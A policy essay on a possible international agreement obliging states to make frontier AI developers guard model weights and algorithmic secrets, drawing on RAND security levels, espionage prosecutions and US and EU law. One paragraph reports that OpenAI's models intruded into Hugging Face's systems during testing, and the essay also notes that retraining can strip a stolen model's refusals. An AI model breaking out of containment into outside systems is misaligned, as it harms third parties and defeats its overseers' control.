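# An international agreement on cybersecurity standards for frontier AI developers

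## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and how well it is guarded

Under an international agreement on cybersecurity standards for frontier AI developers, each participating government would commit to making the AI companies on its territory guard their most advanced models against theft by criminal groups or foreign intelligence services. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the current limit of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in the United States. Governments have a stake in this security because a stolen model may have economic and military value, and because nobody can take back a file once it has been copied. What governments would gain from the agreement, and how much they would have to demand of the companies, depends on what a thief can take and how hard it is to take today.

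### What a thief would want

The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which these systems process text. At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 11 trillion words of output. These figures describe models from 2023, and both costs have surely changed since, but the gap is so wide that the saving would still be large even if they had changed a lot.

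Training a rival model from scratch takes data, unpublished techniques and a great deal of computing power. A thief who has a model's weights needs only its architecture (its structure before training begins) and enough hardware to run it. Many employees must know the architecture, which is a small amount of information, and RAND thought a thief might infer it from the weights.

The developer also has no control over a stolen copy. A company that offers its model over the internet can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and close accounts, but it can't do any of this when a copy runs on someone else's machines. The copy will still tend to refuse certain requests, as it was trained to, but further training can remove that tendency. RAND wrote that once someone has the weights, "abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible". It counted at least one case,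 and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irretrievably, and pointed to press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

Frontier model weights run to terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice or block than the theft of a document. It also helps the defender that few people who use a model at work need to read the weights themselves.

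Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods, code and know-how that make training cheaper or models better, are harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that extends the earlier work on weights, observes that these secrets are scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. The report identifies 44 routes of attack. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which the developer limits the places where anyone can find a complete insight and admits only the staff who need it. Against the most capable states, that could mean isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Such measures are hard to ask of a research laboratory,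 because its work depends on people talking to each other. Even if a government required companies to guard their weights well, the companies could therefore still lose much of their advantage through the theft of algorithmic secrets.

People often use the word "theft" for two other things that call for different remedies. One is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of another. The competitor needs access to a service, which the developer may be selling to the public, and obtains an imitation instead of the original. RAND does include distillation among its routes of attack, since its subject was the mimicry of weights as well as their theft, but better locks on the file do nothing to stop it. (Nor is there any point in locking up an open-weight model, whose developer has already published the weights for anyone to download.)

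The other is a model's own conduct outside its test environment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during testing its models had intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). OpenAI had failed to contain its own models, and no outsider had stolen one, so a standard designed to keep thieves out would only partly address the problem.

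### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

A security standard has to specify how much security is enough, and RAND's 2024 report provides a scale for this, from SL1 to SL5. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 routes by which an attacker might reach a model's weights. Many are familiar to any security department, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords and a compromised supplier. Others are methods of espionage or war, including bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, an armed break-in and a military takeover of the site.

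RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by an operation's resources and skill. For each route and each class, the experts estimated on a scale of 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. RAND assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level at which the corresponding attackers had a realistic chance of using the route it blocks. It adjusted these assignments over several rounds of consultation, so the levels reflect expert judgement rather than a formula. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

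| Level | Attackers the defences should usually withstand | One of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks (OC1) | Multifactor authentication for staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disloyal employees (OC3) | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
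| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations, which can mount more than 100 a year (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

The SL4 measure limits the rate at which data can leave the developer's systems. Answers to customers' questions are tiny compared with the weights, so the limit can let them through while making theft very slow. At one megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days, giving the security team that long to notice. The experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful, with little disruption to legitimate users, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for those users.

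The steps between levels differ in difficulty. SL2 mostly requires applying standard security practices everywhere, without gaps. It offers no protection against insiders, whom RAND regarded as one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. SL3 adds protection against insiders and assumes that the attacker already has some access. It calls for two independent layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose the weights; SL4 calls for four layers and SL5 for eight. At SL4 the developer can no longer trust ordinary hardware or software at critical points and may have to change how it sets up its data centres. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to get there.

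The experts also agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. On the two highest levels, some held that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If negotiators borrowed the scale and set the minimum at SL2 or SL3, they would be close to professional consensus, but the attackers who worry governments most are in OC4 and OC5. Eight of RAND's 38 attack routes are probably out of reach for the three lower classes of attacker and open to one or both of the higher ones, so a company that plans only against criminals and disgruntled staff may never think of them.

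RAND's levels are estimates of which measures would hold off which attackers. RAND did not offer them as a treaty text or a complete standard, and it left others to decide how well a given model should be guarded. Most of the analysis assumes that the thief comes from abroad. RAND warned that weights would be significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A government's commitments to other governments do little to protect a developer when that government is the most dangerous intruder.

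### Where developers stand in late 2026

There is little public evidence of how well AI developers guard against theft, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. In its July 2026 work on algorithmic secrets, RAND wrote that the measures at the lower security levels match industry practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". This is a presumption about the easier measures, and it gives no assurance about defences against states.

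OpenAI made a broader claim in October 2026, when it described its security programme as designed to protect against threats ranging from insiders and cybercriminals to nation states, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). A programme designed to stop nation states can still fail to do so, and the statement doesn't show whether OpenAI's security meets SL3 or SL4.

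*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as working to counter spying by states. *Silicon Valley* (The Korea Daily, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also introduced strict counterintelligence training, which covers attempts to lure employees into compromising relationships. Both steps match measures RAND asked for. Its SL4 benchmark calls for a security team with direct experience of intelligence agencies, because states have methods that nobody else has. But a rich company can hire people faster than it can meet the other SL4 requirements, such as building limits on outgoing data into the hardware and putting four independent layers of defence around the weights. Outsiders can't tell from a company's hiring whether it has done either.

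### What the known cases show

The clearest court case concerns Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, and the FBI said he had acted for the benefit of China's government (Falconer, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China*). To prove economic espionage under US law, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it.

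The indictment alleged that Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, which was written before the verdict. The files are thought to have included specifications of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer for training models. Google detected unauthorised uploads in December 2023. By then Ding had accepted a post as chief technology officer at one Chinese company and founded another, without telling Google. A colleague had also been scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China.

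Ding took no model weights. What he took would help a competitor build the systems for training its own models, and a standard limited to weights would not have covered it. The case also shows how much an insider with legitimate access and ordinary tools could take from one of the world's most experienced technology companies over a year.

A second case is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into a television in a conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using an electronic device to intercept oral communications, the Los Angeles Times reported. The room had no security camera when the recorder was installed, according to The Korea Times' *Employee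 arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

Senior US officials talked about the arrest in terms of foreign threats, but the evidence made public so far does not establish that a foreign government was involved. Investigators reportedly found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's own computer, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings, one of them with representatives of a foreign government. *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, an article on the Italian news site Key4biz, reports that he has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors have said they have no evidence he acted for a foreign government. No foreign government has been charged or accused of directing him. If the allegations hold up, the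 case is about algorithmic secrets and confidential business information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a short conversation can give away this kind of material, and protecting the weight file would not have kept it safe.

According to the summary in IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), the New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s A.I. Giants Have Become Prize Targets for Spies*, published on 2 December 2026, found that the threat came from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as from China. The newspaper's reporters reviewed court files and interviewed more than 20 people, including security specialists, technology company staff and former law enforcement officers. The findings are awkward for an agreement between states because the threat extends well beyond a rivalry between two powers and includes companies, which do not sign treaties.

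A member of Google's security team told the newspaper that suspected "honey traps", in which someone feigns friendship or romance to obtain secrets, had nearly doubled in a year, and that many were aimed at staff in the AI division. This is one person's account, and staff who have just been trained to spot spies will report more suspected cases. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency recorded about 2,900 foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information or technology in the fiscal year 2025, about 7 per cent more than the year before. Its count covers companies and universities with security clearances, a much larger group than the frontier developers.

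The investigation also reported that the Trump administration had disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint unit of the Justice and Commerce departments that had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024. The White House rejected the criticism and pointed to a 42 per cent rise in counterintelligence arrests in 2025, Key4biz reports. Arrest figures don't measure how well companies are defended, because a government can pursue spies vigorously while asking very little of the companies they target.

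Neither prosecution alleges that a foreign state took the weights of a frontier model, but such a theft could have happened without reaching court. The cases that do are mostly those in which a careless employee left evidence. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public, and RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

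### Why hacking by AI raises the bar

RAND's five classes sort attackers by the money, expertise, staff and existing tools they can bring to an operation. AI models now supply some of the expertise and much of the labour. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026*, which describes misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, identifies help at every stage of an intrusion as a larger danger than AI-generated new exploits, because it lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Anthropic has an interest in how people perceive its models, but it is reporting abuse of its own product, which a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate.

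If Anthropic is right, a criminal gang that once belonged in OC2 may manage attacks that the experts in 2024 expected only from OC3, and SL2 measures will stop fewer attackers than they used to, even at a company that has kept them up faithfully. RAND wrote that its scores described feasibility at the time and that some could change substantially. An agreement that fixed a list of measures would therefore become less effective every year unless the parties kept revising the list. A stolen model that is good at hacking could also be used, with its safeguards removed, to carry out further thefts.

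Defenders can use AI models too. According to The Korea Times, OpenAI says it used its own models to analyse the recorder in its conference room and trace it to an employee. A security team can also use a model to find flaws in the company's software before attackers do. But a developer with flawless software can still lose its weights through a bribed technician or a forgotten second copy, and preventing that takes vetting, guards and isolated buildings. Some of the measures at the top of RAND's scale may take years to put in place, while attackers can switch to a better model as soon as they get access to one.

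## How a duty on states would differ from duties on companies

Most current requirements for AI developers to secure their models are company-level obligations, which bind a developer directly through its own pledge, a contract or a domestic law. An international agreement would instead place a duty to secure the models on states, and each state would owe it to the others. A company might do the same work in both cases, but different parties could complain if it failed.

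A state's duty to secure its own developers also differs from a promise not to steal from developers in other states. A government could accept one without the other, for example by requiring strong defences at home while its intelligence services kept breaking into companies abroad.

### What companies have promised and what laws require

Leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares these commitments with eight other frameworks as they stood in June 2026: six US state bills, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. Eight of the nine include measures to protect a model's weights and to keep malicious actors and unauthorised staff away from the model. Only Anthropic's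 proposal left them out, which CSIS found surprising.

No regulator enforces the Seoul commitments, and there is no penalty for breaking them. CSIS counts them among the lightest of the nine frameworks and thinks the text probably reflects negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit. The 20 signatories include a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, but no foreign government can make Zhipu keep its commitments.

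California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, turn a similar promise into law. Developers must publish a protocol covering their risks, mitigations and security measures. They must also report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and on a timetable that depends on severity in California. Neither law requires developers to use an outside evaluator, only to disclose whether they did. Earlier versions of both bills included that requirement, but legislators removed it, in New York after fierce opposition. CSIS reports that the newly approved Illinois SB 315 does include it.

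Developers may redact these protocols before publishing them. They have most reason to redact the details of their security, because a full description of the defences would help an intruder. Outsiders therefore probably learn least about the measures against theft.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not define "adequate". The code of practice gives providers one way to show that they comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from these providers and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

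The United States has no comparable federal law. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would create one. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It would classify "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish and comply with a framework, which must describe their "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

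Every year an independent auditor would test whether the company had followed its own framework. For the largest developers (over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending), a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether the framework itself was good enough. The department could revoke the licence if new technology had made the organisation's methods obsolete.

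The verification organisations would judge a framework by how well it limits "catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes without human oversight or evading control. A foreign competitor that stole a model and used it to catch up commercially would not cause such an incident.

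The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, does not appear to cover theft. In the voluntary, one-page document, each company agrees to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the main passages, in which the companies agree to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord lists cybersecurity, along with biosecurity and chemical threats, as an area where a model might be dangerous. None of the four commitments mentions weights, spies or the defences around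 a company's own networks.

On 3 December the companies and members of the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, CNA reported. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee is to meet to review compliance. These commitments all concern what the models do, so an auditor could find that a company had met every one without checking who can copy its weights.

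The Accord also leaves each auditor considerable freedom. It specifies neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices for their systems, and they could discuss theft at those meetings.

### What changes when a state owes the duty

Suppose a criminal group copies the weights of an American model and uses them to attack hospitals in Japan. Under company-level rules, American authorities might fine the developer, and the Japanese government would have no say. If the United States had agreed to a duty to secure, Japan could hold it to that promise, ask what had gone wrong and demand changes.

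| | Company-level obligation | Duty to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | The developer | The state where the developer operates |
| To whom | Its own government, its customers or the public | The other states in the agreement |
| Who sets the standard | Often the developer, within a minimum set by law | The states, by negotiation |
| Who checks | An internal team, a hired auditor or a domestic regulator | Each state checks its developers; other states or a joint body check the state |
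| What follows a breach | A fine, loss of a licence or contract, or bad publicity | Protest, loss of benefits, or the end of the agreement |
| Does it reach a foreign rival's developers? | Only if they sell into the country or volunteer | Yes, if their state has joined |

Negotiators would have to decide what counts as a breach. Under a duty of result, a state would be in breach whenever a theft succeeded. Few governments would sign that, given RAND's 2024 judgment that no developer could yet withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Under a duty of conduct, a state would comply by setting the agreed requirements, supervising its developers and acting when they fell short. This is fairer, but it would let a government defend itself after any theft by citing the laws it had passed.

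A duty on states is also harder to enforce. A regulator can fine a company or suspend its licence, but nobody can do that to the United States or China. Under many agreements, a state can respond to a violation by threatening to stop complying itself. That threat is weak here, because a government that relaxed security at its own companies to punish another state would mostly expose those companies to theft.

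*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways for a regulator to word requirements for frontier developers. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules as regulators learn more. They assume that safety practices are still immature and that developers are best placed to improve them.

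Their advice is for a single government dealing with companies that it can question and inspect. Between states, a principle such as "keep frontier models secure" would leave each government to judge its own companies, and rival governments would have little reason to believe its verdict. Outsiders could check compliance with rules more easily, but every party might have to consent to each change. To avoid this, the agreement could fix the aim, such as the class of attacker that defences must withstand, and let a technical body revise the list of measures.

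### What only a government can supply

A company can buy guards, locks and software, but it can't intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages, search an employee's home or arrest him. After the recorder was found at OpenAI, it took a criminal investigation to search the engineer's home and electronic devices. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, those searches reportedly turned up similar components and photographs that appeared to be reconnaissance of other parts of the building.

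Jay Clayton has said that companies and the government must both guard against commercial and state-sponsored espionage. He chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump set up in October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that he cited the OpenAI case as evidence of how far people will go, without calling it state-sponsored. He spoke after the task force's first meeting, where it set up committees on incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement.

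Staff vetting also depends on the state. An employer can check references and criminal records, but only a government can check a candidate's name against its intelligence files. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that vetting based on individual risk would let American developers keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. But Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, Mint reports. A duty to secure would intensify this dispute, because a state that promised its partners strict vetting might have to keep those partners' citizens out of sensitive jobs.

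Governments also hold classified warnings about who is planning to steal what. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that the US National Security Agency extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights. The agency would help them detect and analyse threats, and companies would take part voluntarily. Governments can also offer penetration testing, in which a friendly team tries to break in and reports how it did so. A government team may imitate a foreign intelligence service better than a private firm can, because it has studied that service.

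A duty on the state could require its intelligence agencies to help companies, which a law that applies only to companies does not do. This may be the largest practical difference between the two. But an agency that learned of a planned theft by spying on the thief's government might still stay silent, because a warning could expose its source.

### How a promise between states would reach a company

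A state with a duty to secure model weights couldn't carry it out alone, because companies hold the weights. It would have to turn the agreement into domestic law and enforce that law through a licence or an audit, and enforcement would have to change what engineers, guards and managers do each day. A failure at any of these steps could leave the duty unmet.

In the United States, a duty on the government to regulate developers would probably fail first for lack of legal authority. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to work with developers of high-risk models. According to The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the order rules out reading its provisions as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Congress could still pass a mandatory scheme, but a president could not use this order to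 fulfil a promise of one to other countries.

The US government does have some older powers that let it act on a developer within days, without a new statute. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, officials used export controls to restrict foreign access to Fable and to the more capable Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. Officials later lifted the controls on Fable. But an export order of this kind restricts who may have access to a model, and doesn't specify how the developer must protect the weights from theft.

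Secrecy is another obstacle, because other states would find it hard to rely on a promise that the United States kept through rules they had not seen. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the administration's framework for frontier models as a de facto licensing system and notes that it was still unpublished in October. It was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

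The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that AI and data centres weighed heavily on the choice of more than half of voters, according to an exit poll, but that it is still unclear what Congress will do about them. They expect that US states may move faster. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

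Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, each developer writes its own protocol and so sets its own standard. A country with such a law could therefore formally comply with an agreement while its companies promised very little. The FRONTIER Act would narrow this gap by having a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. The effect would depend on how demanding those requirements were.

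The audit is the next weak point. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that OpenAI had put to policymakers and found that its measurement methods, thresholds and assessment institutions were far less developed than its proposal to override state laws. It concluded that most of what would make such a regime work "has yet to be built". Its analysis covered AI regulation in general, but security auditing has the same shortage of expert staff. Auditors under the FRONTIER Act would need experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models, but someone who can test whether a model gives dangerous answers may not know how an intelligence service recruits a technician.

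An auditor who visits once a year can miss a careless change made the week after a visit. The company may also keep copies of its weights in data centres abroad, which its home regulator has no right to enter. An agreement would have to specify whether responsibility for those copies falls on the state where the company has its headquarters or the state where the data centre is located.

### Treaty, resolution, standard or declaration

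A treaty would be the most formal way for states to make the promise. It binds the states that ratify it, even after a change of government. In the United States, it needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which the current administration is unlikely to seek. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI, Mint reports.

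The UN Security Council can bind every member state, including those that had no vote. In 2004 it used this power in Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. A similar resolution on AI models would spare negotiators from collecting each state's signature, but the United States, China and Russia, which each have a veto, would have to support it or at least abstain.

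A non-binding standard with peer review requires less of governments at the start. They agree on good practice, examine one another's laws and supervision, and publish the results. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, works this way and publicly lists countries that fall short. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which several governments launched in November 2024, already brings officials together, but China is not a member. The group's work so far concerns how to test models, and judging whether a building or computer network is secure would require other people.

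In parallel declarations, each government announces its own policy without making it conditional on the other's. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) read the best-known AI example this way. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but not the restraint itself, which each government had its own reasons to exercise whatever the other did.

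The same form might suit model theft. After Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". A duty to secure would have a similar purpose, at least where the thief is a criminal or terrorist group. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments.

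MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to use that dialogue to exchange methods for assessing and reducing risks. They argue that the two governments should not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms. The industry analyst Paul Triolo had suggested that the talks could define red lines on several subjects, including model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase, because the two sides first need to rebuild a minimum of trust.

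The nuclear statement is an imperfect precedent, however. A president commands his country's nuclear forces and can decide to keep humans in charge of them, but he does not run OpenAI or Google. A declaration that frontier models will be secure would commit private companies to expensive changes, and without a domestic law behind it, a government would be promising something it couldn't deliver. A declaration also gives a government no reason to protect its developers if it doesn't already have one.

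### The case for domestic rules alone

If so much depends on domestic law, a government might reasonably skip the international agreement and write the law itself. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), shows what this could involve by examining seven American regimes that make firms adopt security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Agencies or industry bodies set up these regimes because they believed the market alone would not produce enough security.

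Four elements proved essential: an institution with authority and expertise, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Where one was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more common. Mitch and colleagues sketched three regimes for AI developers and a fourth approach that relies on voluntary cooperation. They rated all four on how much security each would bring, how likely firms would be to comply, and how much it would burden industry.

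| Approach | What would make developers comply | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | An act of Congress, inspections, penalties and suspension of operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The risk of losing federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | The risk of losing a certificate and the reputation that goes with it | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
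| Self-regulation with government help | Market forces | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements about regimes that don't exist yet, but the reasoning behind them is plausible. A scheme that developers may leave has to be lenient enough to keep them in. Mitch and colleagues think the mandatory regime, which would combine audits, in-person inspections and government penetration tests, has the most potential to defend against foreign states. The fourth approach would still improve security somewhat, since developers could get more access to government intelligence, penetration testing and staff vetting without a new regulator.

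One government can do all of this without other countries' consent and without giving rivals a right to ask how American laboratories protect themselves. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published by the legal and policy forum Just Security in November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions. On this view, the country with the most valuable models has the most to lose and should protect them whether or not others do the same, since waiting for an agreement would only give thieves more time.

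That argument is strong for the country's own developers, but it does little to address theft from developers elsewhere. A terrorist group that wanted a dangerous model could look for a slightly older or weaker one in a country with laxer rules instead of robbing the best-guarded company in the world. IAPS puts China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If that gap holds, the capabilities that make an American model worth securing this winter will be present in a Chinese model by next autumn, and American security law will not protect the Chinese model.

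Domestic law has some reach abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, and the FRONTIER Act covers developers engaged in "interstate or foreign commerce". A regulator can threaten to shut a foreign company out of the market, but it can't send inspectors into a laboratory in another country without that country's permission. A developer that sells only at home, or builds a model for its own government, can ignore the threat.

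The case for a duty between states rests on the models that foreign companies keep private, now or in the future. MacCarthy and Schonander say almost all of China's models are open source, which leaves little to protect there today. To secure private models abroad, a government needs the cooperation of the state where they are held. At the end of 2026, the United States would be asking that state to legally require a standard that no US federal law requires of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

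## The case that self-interest would bring states to sign

On the most hopeful view, governments would agree to secure their developers because each of them would gain by it, even if none cared about the others. The argument has four steps:

1. A stolen frontier model has economic and military value.
2. The developer's home state bears much of the loss.
3. Theft by outsiders, such as criminal or terrorist groups, harms other states too.
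4. Each state therefore gains if all of them secure their developers.

Self-interest gives a state reason to sign an agreement only if the state would provide too little security when acting alone. Otherwise it could provide the security on its own, and an agreement would seem to add nothing. Whether it would do too little depends on how the losses from a theft are divided among states.

### What the home state loses

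The models most worth stealing may be ones that developers have not released, either because they are still building and testing them or because they use them only inside the company. IAPS's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes the theft of these models as the real risk to US interests, because they are the frontier of American work and could strengthen China's military and economy. A rival can already study and imitate a model that is on sale, but stealing an unreleased one would give it abilities that the victim's government might not know to prepare for.

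In April 2026 the leading American companies developed models so powerful that they decided not to release them immediately, according to *China's own Mythos is coming*, a Financial Times opinion article by a former US national security official. The writer calls these models the most capable cyberweapons yet. That description suits the article's aim of persuading Washington to block Chinese access to advanced technology, but the companies also gave up sales by holding the models back. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive security work.

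An article in War on the Rocks (2025) puts the stakes much higher. It argues that China might develop artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) before the United States, possibly through espionage, and that this would give China "a strategic monopoly on global power". One theft would probably achieve less, because the stolen model would not improve and the developer may have a better one within months. To keep up, the thief would have to steal again or use the copy to build a successor, which takes chips and expertise.

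Theft in other industries gives some idea of what a company and its country can lose. Heiding and Inglis recount two cases in *America's Endangered AI* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay. In 2004 Chinese hackers took patents and know-how from Nortel Networks, then Canada's largest technology company. Nortel declared bankruptcy in 2009, and the Chinese firm Huawei moved into the market it left. In 2011 the Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel stole control software from American Superconductor, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and stock value and cut hundreds of jobs. Sinovel later sold turbines in the United States that contained the stolen software.

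The American Superconductor case is better evidence than the Nortel case, because the stolen software turned up in the thief's products. Nortel failed five years after the intrusion, and the essay doesn't show how much the theft contributed. Heiding and Inglis also cite a catalogue of more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024, compiled by researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley. The catalogue shows that foreign theft from technology companies is common enough for a government to plan for, although a list of successful thefts can't show how often defences worked.

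Part of the damage from such thefts falls on the public, through lost jobs and taxes and a weaker military position. Theft can also undermine a government's other policies. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to slow China's AI development. *Geopolitical Considerations*, an analysis by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, warns that access to model weights could help rival countries build stronger AI industries and undercut those chip controls. The analysis is about open-weight models, but a stolen copy would help its holder in the same way. A company has little reason to count this loss when it decides how much to spend on security.

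US officials already describe the copying of models as a national loss. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distillation "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology", Lawfare reports. Treasury Secretary Bessent said sanctions were an option. The US government would presumably regard the theft of a model itself as worse than distillation, which only produces an imitation.

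The argument so far applies to the state with the best models. A government whose developers are behind has less to lose to a rival, because the rival already has better models.

### What other states lose

A criminal or terrorist group that steals a model may use it to harm people in any country. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to attack organisations in 14 countries. The hackers did not need to steal the model's weights, because DeepSeek publishes them, but the attacks show how widely harm can spread when outsiders run a capable model on their own machines.

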